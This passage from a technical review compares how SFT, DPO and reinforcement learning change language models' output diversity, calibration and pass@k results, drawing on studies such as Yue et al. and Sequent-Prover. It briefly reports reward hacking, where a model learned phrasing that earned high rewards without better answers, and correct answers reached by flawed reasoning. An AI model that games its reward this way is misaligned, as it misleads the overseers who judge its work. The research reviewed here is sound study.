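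The Think version went through SFT on reasoning written by two other models, then DPO and RLVR. The Instruct version started from the Think model after SFT and went through more SFT, on answers from more varied sources, then DPO and RLVR. A third group, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over all tasks.

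| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest share of the loss in variety in both versions that included it. DPO removed little from Think, which had little variety left, and much more from Instruct, whose broader SFT data had restored some. A small drop at the DPO stage therefore does not show that DPO itself has little effect on variety. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the SFT data from that of the training order, because Instruct's SFT started from a model whose variety had already been reduced.

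On story prompts, Think's stories became more alike in meaning (semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20), while their wording became more varied (syntactic diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80). An AI judge still preferred both Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models' stories were nearly as varied as the base model's, and the judge preferred them to the base model's only about half the time. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, Think lost 78% of its semantic diversity. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings can be used to measure how similar the answers became, but not to identify which viewpoints disappeared.

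### Raters who prefer familiar text

For the part of the loss that comes from preference training, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a cause in the data. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do the same, they will favour the more typical of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and write the reward as:

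r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + ε

Here r_true is the answer's real merit, and π_ref(y), its probability under the reference model, stands in for how typical it is. α is the strength of the bias, and ε is a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Putting this reward into the formula for the RLHF optimum turns the bias into an exponent:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

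The symbol ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one". Suppose one of two equally good jokes is twice as likely as the other under the reference model. Without the bias, γ is 1 and the optimum keeps the ratio at two to one, as GX-Chen and colleagues showed for answers with equal rewards. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, γ is 3 and the ratio becomes eight to one. A ratio of ten to one would become a thousand to one. A smaller β strengthens the effect. Unlike the sharpening that Slocum and colleagues derived, this effect doesn't require raters to disagree.

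To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from another base model, GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

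These estimates support a positive α, but part of it may reflect real differences in quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more helpful and more probable. The estimates also cannot be used directly in the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues averaged the log-probability over the tokens of each answer, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

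Typicality bias also doesn't explain the diversity lost during SFT, because SFT uses no preference comparisons. Zhang and colleagues themselves measured such a loss when they had successive versions of Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, continue poems. Semantic diversity, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 45.4 for the base model, 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO, so about 70% of the drop came before preference training.

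### Getting variety back with a different prompt

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no training. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee several times, the user asks for five jokes about coffee together with their probabilities. The idea is that a narrowed model gives its most typical joke when asked for one, but the most typical answer to the new request is a varied set. The table shows semantic diversity averaged over several commercial and open models, followed by human ratings of how different two outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

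| Task | One answer at a time | Several at once | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 / 1.90 | 18.3 / 2.07 | 21.9 / 2.39 |
| Stories | 22.2 / 2.74 | 29.6 / 2.76 | 34.7 / 3.06 |
| Jokes | 30.0 / 1.83 | 58.8 / 2.93 | 62.5 / 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement in variety comes from asking for several at once. For stories, human raters saw almost no benefit when the prompt asked for a plain list, and a modest benefit when it also asked for probabilities. After DPO, Tulu 3 retained 66.8% of the base model's diversity on the poem task with verbalized sampling, which asks for several responses and their probabilities, compared with 23.8% when the prompt asked for one poem at a time.

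Both figures come from the same weights, so much of the variety that DPO seemed to have removed was not lost, but training had made it less likely under the ordinary prompt. However, a third of the diversity did not come back, and a similar average distance between poems does not show that the model can still write the particular poems the base model would have written. A model writing a list can also see its earlier items and avoid repeating them, so the items are not independent draws and do not show what repeated sampling from the ordinary prompt would produce.

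Karouzos and colleagues seem to contradict this. They conclude from Olmo 3 that changes at inference time alone cannot solve the problem. In the experiment they base this on, stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered lowered accuracy on the harder tasks and did not restore diversity, apart from small increases on stories and on instructions with strict formats. That rules out the reasoning format as the main cause of the narrowing. It doesn't rule out that other prompts could restore diversity, and they did not test requests for several answers at once.

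*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) shows how a view can become progressively harder to elicit. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of questions about cultural values, such as individual choice against loyalty to a group. They used SFT on all three models, and also DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. Early in SFT, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions when the prompt expressed no preference, but they could still argue for the other side on request. With more training, or with a weaker KL penalty in RLHF and DPO, they increasingly chose the favoured side even when the prompt told them to take the opposite one. Their ability to argue for the other side in their own words lasted longer, but it also declined.

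In most of these failures, the model could no longer tell which of two answers expressed the requested view. Dierking and colleagues then trained the models only to recognise which answer matched which view. This restored much of their ability to follow the instruction and left their default preference mostly unchanged. So a model that fails to follow a direct instruction may still have the underlying ability, which a little training can recover. The original training was deliberately one-sided, though, and ordinary preference data mixes many aims, so it may not push any one view as far.

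### Counting only the answers that work

Diversity scores computed over all outputs give credit for bad ones, because a model that writes nonsense half the time will have very dissimilar answers. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore measured what they call effective semantic diversity, which is the number of valid answers with different meanings divided by the total number sampled.

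Shypula and colleagues tested this mainly on code, where a computer can check both validity and meaning. Each of 108 prompts described an input, such as a list of number pairs, and let the model write any function that used it. The researchers drew 32 programs per prompt from models in the Llama and Tulu families, and compared versions with different training. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs had the same meaning if they gave identical outputs on all the tests.

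Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models had lower diversity than SFT models when the score ignored quality, in line with the earlier studies, but higher effective semantic diversity, which takes quality into account. This gain over SFT was large for models trained with reinforcement learning, but small and not statistically significant for DPO alone. Among valid programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more, but they produced so many more valid programs that the number of different ones still rose.

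A made-up example shows how both results can hold. Suppose an SFT model writes a valid program 10 times in 32, and its valid programs are spread evenly over 1,000 different behaviours. After preference fine-tuning, it writes a valid program 24 times in 32, but spread over only 30 behaviours. On average:

| | SFT | After preference fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs in 32 samples | 10 | 24 |
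| Different valid behaviours in 32 samples | 10 | 17 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Chance that two valid programs behave identically | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Different valid behaviours in 1,000 samples | 268 | 30 |

A user who wants a few usable ideas is better off with the tuned model, although its range is far narrower. In this example, the advantage lasts until just under 90 samples, when the tuned model begins to run out of new behaviours. After that, the SFT model produces more distinct valid programs. Shypula and colleagues drew only 32 samples per prompt, and they call for further work on whether some kinds of models run out of new programs sooner than others.

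On 100 story prompts, Shypula and colleagues also found higher effective diversity after preference tuning, but the result is harder to interpret because the score combines quality with dissimilarity. An AI judge rated the quality of each story from 0 to 1 and the similarity of each pair. A pair's score is the product of the two stories' qualities and their dissimilarity. If typical quality rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the product of the two qualities rises from 0.25 to 0.64, so the score rises unless dissimilarity falls by more than 61%. Dissimilarity on its own did fall in their comparison, which a reader may accept in exchange for better stories, unless they want stories that differ from each other.

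## Preference fine-tuning on tasks with checkable answers

When a program can mark each answer right or wrong, evaluators can measure pass@k and pass^k before and after preference fine-tuning. Few have done so, and there is much less evidence than for RLVR, where researchers have compared models using a hundred or more attempts per problem. In the fullest study of DPO, models made four attempts on most problems and 16 on a small set. Another study used 128 attempts but left out the model that DPO started from. Most of the others report a single attempt.

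The studies also build their preference pairs differently. Some pair an answer that passes a correctness check with one that fails, so the training signal resembles that of RLVR, except that the answers come from a fixed collection. Others use general preference data, where the preferred answer may be clearer or more thorough but is not necessarily more likely to be correct.

### Sequent-Prover

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to answer reasoning questions using Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. The model translates the question into Z3's input language, reads the result, repairs its translation if necessary and then answers. Another model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, wrote about 14,000 attempts at the training problems, of which 10,785 reached the right answer with a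 meaningful Z3 program. The Qwen models first learned to imitate the successful attempts through SFT. They were then trained with DPO on pairs labelled by correctness and use of the solver rather than by human taste. Each pair matched a successful attempt with one at the same problem that had failed, or that had reached the right answer with weak support from Z3.

The main test covered 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each. Stability is the researchers' name for pass^4 divided by pass@4.

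| Model | Measure | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | pass@1 | 0.856 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| 4B | pass@4 | 0.970 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| 4B | pass^4 | 0.641 | 0.892 | 0.917 |
| 4B | Stability | 0.661 | 0.896 | 0.919 |
| 9B | pass@1 | 0.948 | 0.972 | 0.977 |
| 9B | pass@4 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| 9B | pass^4 | 0.858 | 0.923 | 0.934 |
| 9B | Stability | 0.863 | 0.926 | 0.936 |
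| 27B | pass@1 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| 27B | pass@4 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 27B | pass^4 | 0.977 | 0.971 | 0.986 |
| 27B | Stability | 0.979 | 0.972 | 0.986 |

DPO raised every measure at every size, so consistency and success over four attempts improved together. SFT produced most of the improvement in the two smaller models, including about 25 of the 28 points the 4B model gained in pass^4. In the 27B model, SFT slightly lowered pass^4, but DPO then raised it above its starting level.

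Pass@4 is a weak test of the ceiling here. Many of the questions are multiple choice, and four random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 68% of the time. The scores are also so close to 1 that they have little room to rise. Counting which problems each model solved is more informative. At 4B, the SFT and DPO models solved the same 7,213 problems at least once, while the DPO model alone solved another 25 and the SFT model alone solved another 8. The DPO model alone solved 13 problems at 9B and 7 at 27B, compared with 8 and 0 for the SFT model alone.

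If DPO had changed nothing, a problem that only one model solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 8 would then occur about 1 time in 200, and one as uneven as 7 to 0 about 1 time in 64. A split at least as uneven as 13 to 8 would occur more than a third of the time. The DPO model may still be able to solve the 8 problems that only the SFT model solved at 4B, because a model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 24% chance of failing all four attempts.

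The untrained 4B model failed all four attempts on 215 problems, and the DPO model solved 96% of these at least once. Part of that gain comes from learning to use Z3. The share of Z3 calls that ended in an error fell from 41% to 19% after SFT and stayed at 19% after DPO.

Ganguly and colleagues also compared several recipes for the 4B model on 1,000 problems from five hard benchmarks that they had kept out of training:

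| Training | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.585 | 0.715 | 0.409 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.603 | 0.718 | 0.439 |
| SFT, then DPO with three quality levels | 0.586 | 0.699 | 0.419 |
| SFT, then more SFT | 0.591 | 0.700 | 0.440 |

The main DPO recipe again raised both pass@4 and pass^4. In the last two rows, pass^4 rose while pass@4 fell, which would be a trade of ceiling for consistency if the differences were real. The researchers give no error bars, but if 10% to 20% of problems switched between solved and unsolved, the standard error of a difference between two models would be roughly 1.0 to 1.4 points. The main recipe's 0.3-point gain in pass@4 is then noise, and the other two rows' falls of about 1.5 points could easily be noise too. The main recipe's 3.0-point gain in pass^4 probably is not noise, but extra SFT with the same amount of computation produced the same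 gain, so preference pairs were not necessary for it.

In a third test, the researchers drew 16 attempts at each of 180 problems, from the untrained 4B model and from the post-trained one:

| Attempts (k) | pass@k, untrained | pass@k, trained | pass^k, untrained | pass^k, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.657 | 0.869 | 0.657 | 0.869 |
| 4 | 0.848 | 0.948 | 0.395 | 0.743 |
| 16 | 0.911 | 0.967 | 0.139 | 0.572 |

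The untrained model leaves between 2.6 and 2.9 times as many problems unsolved as the trained one at every k that Ganguly and colleagues report, with no downward trend. So although the gap in pass@k narrows from 21 points to 6, the results up to 16 attempts don't suggest that the untrained model would catch up. However, 16 is a small number of attempts for measuring a ceiling. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so chance variation in training could account for some of the smaller differences in all three tests.

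### General preferences and 128 attempts

Slocum and colleagues applied DPO (β = 0.1) to Mistral-7B after SFT on chat conversations. Their preference data came from UltraFeedback, a large, general collection of answers rated by an AI model. They then sampled 128 solutions to each of 400 problems, 200 from GSM8K (school-level word problems) and 200 from MATH (competition problems).

They compared DPO with their own method, soft preference learning, which weights the two parts of the KL penalty separately. At the optimum of soft preference learning, an answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the DPO optimum raised to the power 1/T. T therefore acts as a temperature on whole answers, whereas ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time. They also sampled from the DPO model at a higher ordinary temperature. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt,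 followed by the percentage solved in 128 attempts.

| Problems | DPO | DPO, sampled at temperature 1.1 | Soft preference learning, T = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 34.2 / 98.8 | 26.4 / 98.5 | 24.3 / 98.4 |
| GSM8K, medium | 9.0 / 85.3 | 6.1 / 80.2 | 5.8 / 81.1 |
| GSM8K, hard | 1.4 / 48.8 | 1.2 / 54.1 | 1.2 / 58.3 |
| MATH, easy | 22.5 / 92.8 | 17.0 / 94.5 | 18.0 / 92.6 |
| MATH, medium | 5.4 / 69.1 | 3.7 / 62.7 | 3.4 / 62.0 |
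| MATH, hard | 0.9 / 28.0 | 0.9 / 30.6 | 0.8 / 29.2 |

Ordinary DPO did best on a single attempt and kept its lead on medium problems even after 128 attempts. On the hard GSM8K problems, samplers with more varied output overtook it between 16 and 64 attempts, and soft preference learning finished almost ten points ahead. Raising DPO's sampling temperature from 1 to 1.1 closed more than half of that gap without retraining. Raising it to 1.2 hurt performance, and the model solved only 21.7% of the hard GSM8K problems in 128 attempts.

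The advantage of soft preference learning is uncertain. If about a third of the 200 GSM8K problems were in the hard group, a ten-point difference is six or seven problems. Slocum and colleagues repeated the test with min-p sampling, which discards tokens much less likely than the top one. With this sampling method, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and soft preference learning did best on the hard MATH problems.

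Slocum and colleagues point out that for any single problem, the temperature with the highest probability of success per attempt, p, is best for any number of attempts, because pass@k rises with p. The best temperature for a whole set of problems can still increase with k, because with many attempts a lower p does little harm on easy problems, while a small increase in p helps on hard ones. Slocum and colleagues also blame repetition, since 30 to 40% of the solutions in 128 samples duplicated earlier ones, but avoiding duplicates improves pass@k only if it also raises p.

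The experiment has no results for the SFT model that DPO started from, so it cannot show whether DPO raised or lowered the ceiling. It supports the narrower conclusion that, at a temperature of 1, this DPO model's answers varied too little when it had many attempts at hard problems.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer an indirect comparison for RLHF in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters at ByteDance, with a reward that combined a learned judge and, for some tasks, automatic checks. The entropy of the answers fell steadily during training. With one attempt, the finished model performed only about as well as the SFT model did when a reward model picked the best of its five answers. In an early run, the overall test score peaked at around 3,500 steps and then declined, because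 the model had learned phrasing that earned high rewards without improving the answers.

### Single attempts and repeated training runs

Studies that give a model one attempt per problem test whether DPO raises accuracy by more than chance, but they cannot measure a ceiling. Li (2026, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*) trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K problems, using preference pairs drawn from the models' own answers. The table gives accuracy in percent when the model always picks the most likely token.

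| Model size | Before | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| 1.5B | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 |
| 3B | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 |
| 7B | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 |

DPO improved on the starting model at every size, but SFT did as well or better at all but the largest. Some of the gains may come from learning the required format. Before training, the 3B model scored 10.7% when the checker required an exact format and 62.9% when it accepted other formats.

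Li also repeated the training with different random seeds. DPO on the 1.5B model averaged 49.1% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and 49.8% over five other runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3. So few runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but an 18-point gain is far larger than it. However, none of the DPO variants Li tried beat the original by a statistically significant margin. Li's first repeated runs gave identical results because a software bug had removed the effect of the seed, so identical results from different seeds may reflect a bug rather than a stable method.

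Published error bars can measure variation in sampling or variation between training runs. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports DPO scores over five seeds, with standard deviations from 0.2 to 5.7 points, but those seeds control only how the finished model samples its answers. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead repeats the training three times, and the gains from its variant of DPO are about 10 to 15 times the standard deviation between runs. Neither paper reports how pass@k or pass^k varies across these repetitions. Two training runs with the same average score could still succeed on different problems.

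The choice of preference pairs can determine whether DPO helps. In *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025), DPO with randomly chosen pairs lowered accuracy on MATH by 0.8 to 1.1 points, averaged over five seeds, while slightly raising it on GSM8K. DPO did better with pairs whose wrong answers a verifier had selected as especially instructive.

In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) found similar sensitivity even though all their pairs set a correct solution against an incorrect one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs from four ways of generating solutions. With the best of these, DPO raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 48.2% to 52.4% in the best of five passes through the data. The average over all five was 50.2%, so reporting only the best pass hides how much accuracy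 varied between passes. With solutions from a tree search, the average was 42.8%, well below the starting model.

### Confidence that does not follow accuracy

A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives 80% probability are correct about 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. OpenAI reported in 2023 that RLHF worsened GPT-4's calibration, and later studies found the same in smaller models. Slocum and colleagues found that their DPO model was less calibrated than the SFT model it was trained from on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Soft preference learning at a slightly higher T lowered the calibration error without lowering accuracy.

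The training objectives explain much of this. Pretraining and SFT use log loss, which is lowest on average when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Suppose that, for a certain kind of question, answer A is correct 60% of the time and B otherwise, and the model cannot distinguish the cases. Log loss then favors giving A a probability of 60%. But if training rewards only correct answers, always choosing A is best, because it is right 60% of the time, while choosing A 60% of the time and B otherwise is right only 52% of the time. A KL penalty reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. With β = 0.1 and a calibrated reference model, the optimal policy gives A a probability of about 92%.

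Overconfidence of this kind is also a trade between consistency and the ceiling:

| Policy | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A 60% of the time | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Always choose A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Always choosing A improves single-attempt accuracy and makes the model far more consistent, but the model then gets every question whose answer is B wrong. Correct labels do not prevent this, because the model cannot distinguish those questions from the ones whose answer is A. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), both DPO and reinforcement learning worsened the calibration of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, while SFT on the same data left it well calibrated. For the classification tasks, each DPO pair contrasted the correct label with a random wrong one.

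General preference data adds a further cause. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that preference training teaches a model to favour one answer in a pair more strongly than people do. They argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model commits to one option whether or not it is correct. On questions from three benchmarks, they measured calibration errors of 14% to 20% in four models trained with RLHF or DPO. They chose those models because their calibration was poor, so the figures do not represent aligned models in general. The official Llama 3.1 8B, which they left out, was reasonably calibrated.

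Much of the damage was reversible. After further SFT on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the four models' errors fell to between 2% and 7%, and their accuracy rose slightly. Dividing the models' scores by a fitted temperature, which requires no retraining, also helped, but less.

RLVR can also leave a model overconfident. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), GRPO was about 3% more accurate than SFT on average but did little to reduce the starting model's extreme overconfidence. SFT cut the calibration error to about 7% on one task and 4% on another.

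The comparison with base models also depends on whether the model reasons before answering. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B and finds the DPO version significantly miscalibrated, and the base and SFT versions less so. But on mathematics questions, base models were well calibrated only when they had to answer immediately. When they could reason step by step first, they became poorly calibrated, even though they had no preference training.

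## The finding that base models overtake RL-trained models

Yue and colleagues published the best-known comparison of models before and after RLVR in April 2025. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The crossover is the number of attempts at which the base model takes the lead.

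### Models, tasks and curves

| Task | Starting model | Trained model | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B; Llama 3.1 8B | SimpleRL-Zoo, trained with GRPO | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B; Qwen2.5-32B | Oat-Zero-7B; DAPO-32B | AIME 2024 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CodeR1-Zero | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
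| Code | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepCoder-14B | LiveCodeBench |
| Images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The same model after GRPO on geometry problems | MathVista, MathVision |

In mathematics, RLVR started directly from pretrained models. In code, the starting models had already been instruction-tuned or distilled (SFT on a stronger model's answers), so "base model" there means only the model before RLVR.

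Yue and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without worked examples. They sampled 128 answers per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two sets of competition problems. With this prompt, the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text, but some of their many attempts succeeded.

The base models eventually overtook the RL-trained models on all the mathematics benchmarks. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems, many from physics, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128, or roughly 24 problems. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO began far ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind. The pattern was the same on the code and image tests.

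On any single problem, pass@k rises with p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, so a crossover can happen only if training lowers p on some problems while raising the average. Suppose a base model solves each problem in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves 80% of the problems in half of its attempts and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 2% to 40%, but its pass@k cannot exceed 80%, and the base model overtakes it at 80 attempts.

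Yue and colleagues found a similar shift in Qwen2.5-7B on Minerva. After RLVR, more problems had success rates near 100%, fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, and more had no successes. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

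### Are the trained model's answers already in the base model?

To test whether RLVR had introduced new reasoning, Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each successive token of a text. They sampled 16 answers to each of two AIME problems from both the base model and the RLVR-trained model. The base model gave the trained model's answers perplexities as low as those of its own most typical answers. They infer that the base model was already likely to produce such answers.

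The test used only two problems, and perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can miss a single unlikely step. In a 1,000-token answer, a token with a one-in-a-million probability raises perplexity by only about 1.4% compared with a token that was certain. The test shows that the trained model's answers have ordinary perplexity under the base model, but it cannot rule out that a decisive step was unlikely.

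Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six RL algorithms, without a KL penalty, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. They tested the models on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256, in percent.

| Model | Omni-MATH | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 / 69.2 | 75.2 / 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 / 67.5 | 73.5 / 96.6 |
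| RLOO | 28.1 / 69.2 | 75.0 / 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 / 69.7 | 75.4 / 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 / 67.0 | 75.6 / 96.4 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues treat the base model's pass@256 as an upper bound on what RLVR could achieve in one attempt, and every algorithm fell 41 to 45 points short of it on Omni-MATH. But at 256 attempts, three of the six algorithms were slightly ahead of the base model on Omni-MATH, and all six were ahead on MATH500. The base model took a clear lead only as GRPO training continued. Between 150 and 450 steps, pass@1 on Omni-MATH rose by 3 points while pass@256 fell by more than 4.

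Some changes to the method narrowed the deficit but did not remove it. Sampling 32 answers per training problem instead of 8 improved pass@k at large k, as did raising the sampling temperature to make the trained model's output as random as the base model's. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably.

Unlike the RL-trained models, the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stayed well above its base model across the whole pass@k curve. It had learned from the long solutions of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can bring in new reasoning patterns from a teacher, whereas current RLVR does not elicit fundamentally new ones and leaves a model's reasoning capacity "bounded by" that of its base model. They don't claim that reinforcement learning must have this limit, and they suggest larger-scale training,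 better exploration and interaction with an environment as ways to overcome it. In their NeurIPS talk, they confined the conclusion to current RLVR "in the open-source community", though they also reported the pattern in Magistral Medium, a stronger model from Mistral.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

On math problems, the verifier usually checks only the final answer, which a model can reach by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. If base models make more varied guesses than RL-trained models, the base models' lead at large k could come partly from lucky guesses.

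Yue and colleagues checked this by reading each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems because a model could occasionally answer them correctly without any reasoning. On the hardest of the rest, the base model had a valid solution to five of six problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model to four of six. In the image test, both models had valid solutions to seven of eight. These checks show that base models can solve hard problems properly, but the AIME sample is too small to show which model solves more.

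Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, graded the reasoning on a much larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning that leads to it, are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version. An 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek graded each solution three times, and the researchers reported results for solutions that passed at least once, by majority and every time. They repeated the grading with two other models, the larger of which, gpt-oss-120b, gave these majority results for 1,024 attempts at each problem:

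| Test (30 problems each) | Model | Solved, counting answers only | Solved with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Base | 26 | 15 |
| AIME 2024 | After RLVR | 27 | 23 |
| AIME 2025 | Base | 23 | 9 |
| AIME 2025 | After RLVR | 26 | 23 |

AIME 2025 is the cleaner test because it took place after the base model's training data ended. The trained model solved three more problems than the base model when only the answer counted, and 14 more when the reasoning also had to be sound. On one problem, the base model gave the right answer 160 times, but the grader accepted none of those solutions. The trained model gave the right answer 154 times, 136 of them with sound reasoning.

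Seven of the 23 problems the trained model solved had five or fewer accepted solutions out of 1,024, so a few grading mistakes could have produced those successes. The trained model still leads if a problem counts as solved only with more than five accepted solutions, solving 16 problems to the base model's 8.

The grader could still favour the trained model. Its instructions treated missing steps as errors, and the base model writes much shorter solutions. On the training problems, the base model's accepted solutions had a median length of 862 tokens, compared with 2,266 for the trained model. Wen and colleagues read some of the rejected solutions and agreed that they contained serious errors, but others may have been valid but terse. They also acknowledge that the trained model's mistakes are subtler and easier for a grader to miss.

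The trained model also reached many right answers by faulty reasoning. On one AIME 2024 problem, it consistently gave the right answer (1,010 of 1,024 attempts), but only 48 had sound reasoning.

Wen and colleagues explain why rewarding answers alone can nevertheless improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. If a share c of the attempts have sound reasoning, the average GRPO advantages of the two kinds of attempt are:

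sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ

unsound reasoning: −c(α − β)/σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the reward. As long as α exceeds β, training favours sound reasoning on average. With α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and c = 0.1, a sound attempt has an average advantage of about 1.4, and an unsound one about −0.16. But an unsound attempt that happens to get the right answer receives the same reward as a sound one, and once every attempt at a problem is right, the rewards no longer differ, so GRPO cannot correct any remaining flawed reasoning. In the researchers' DAPO run, about 30% of right answers to a typical mastered training problem still had flawed reasoning after 400 steps. The argument also covers only the training problems, so it does not guarantee better reasoning on new ones.

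Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) called pass@k itself a flawed measure of reasoning in an early version of their paper. The 2026 version limits the criticism to mathematics, and even there lucky guesses do not explain every result. On MATH500 and AMC 2023, the base model could solve most problems soundly with enough attempts. On Minerva, where Yue and colleagues found the 9-point lead, RLVR brought no improvement even when only answers reached by sound reasoning counted. Minerva's answers take many forms and are harder to guess than whole numbers. Wen and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to DAPO's training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

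### Code, where luck rarely helps

The objection about guessing is weak for code, but studies of code also disagree. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models overtook CodeR1-Zero and DeepCoder. Wen and colleagues tested two other models, AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B, both trained with RLVR from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. AceReason kept a clear lead over the starting model up to 1,024 attempts on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench. Skywork also kept a clear lead up to 1,024 attempts on the one version they tried, and its lead at large k came from the medium and hard problems.

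Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested the same two models on LiveCodeBench v6 with 2,048 attempts. AceReason solved 63.4% of the problems and its starting model solved 64.1%, a difference of one problem. The starting model may have caught up between 1,024 and 2,048 attempts, or the two studies may have used different settings. Either way, guessing is an unlikely explanation, and the result seems to depend on which model was trained and how.

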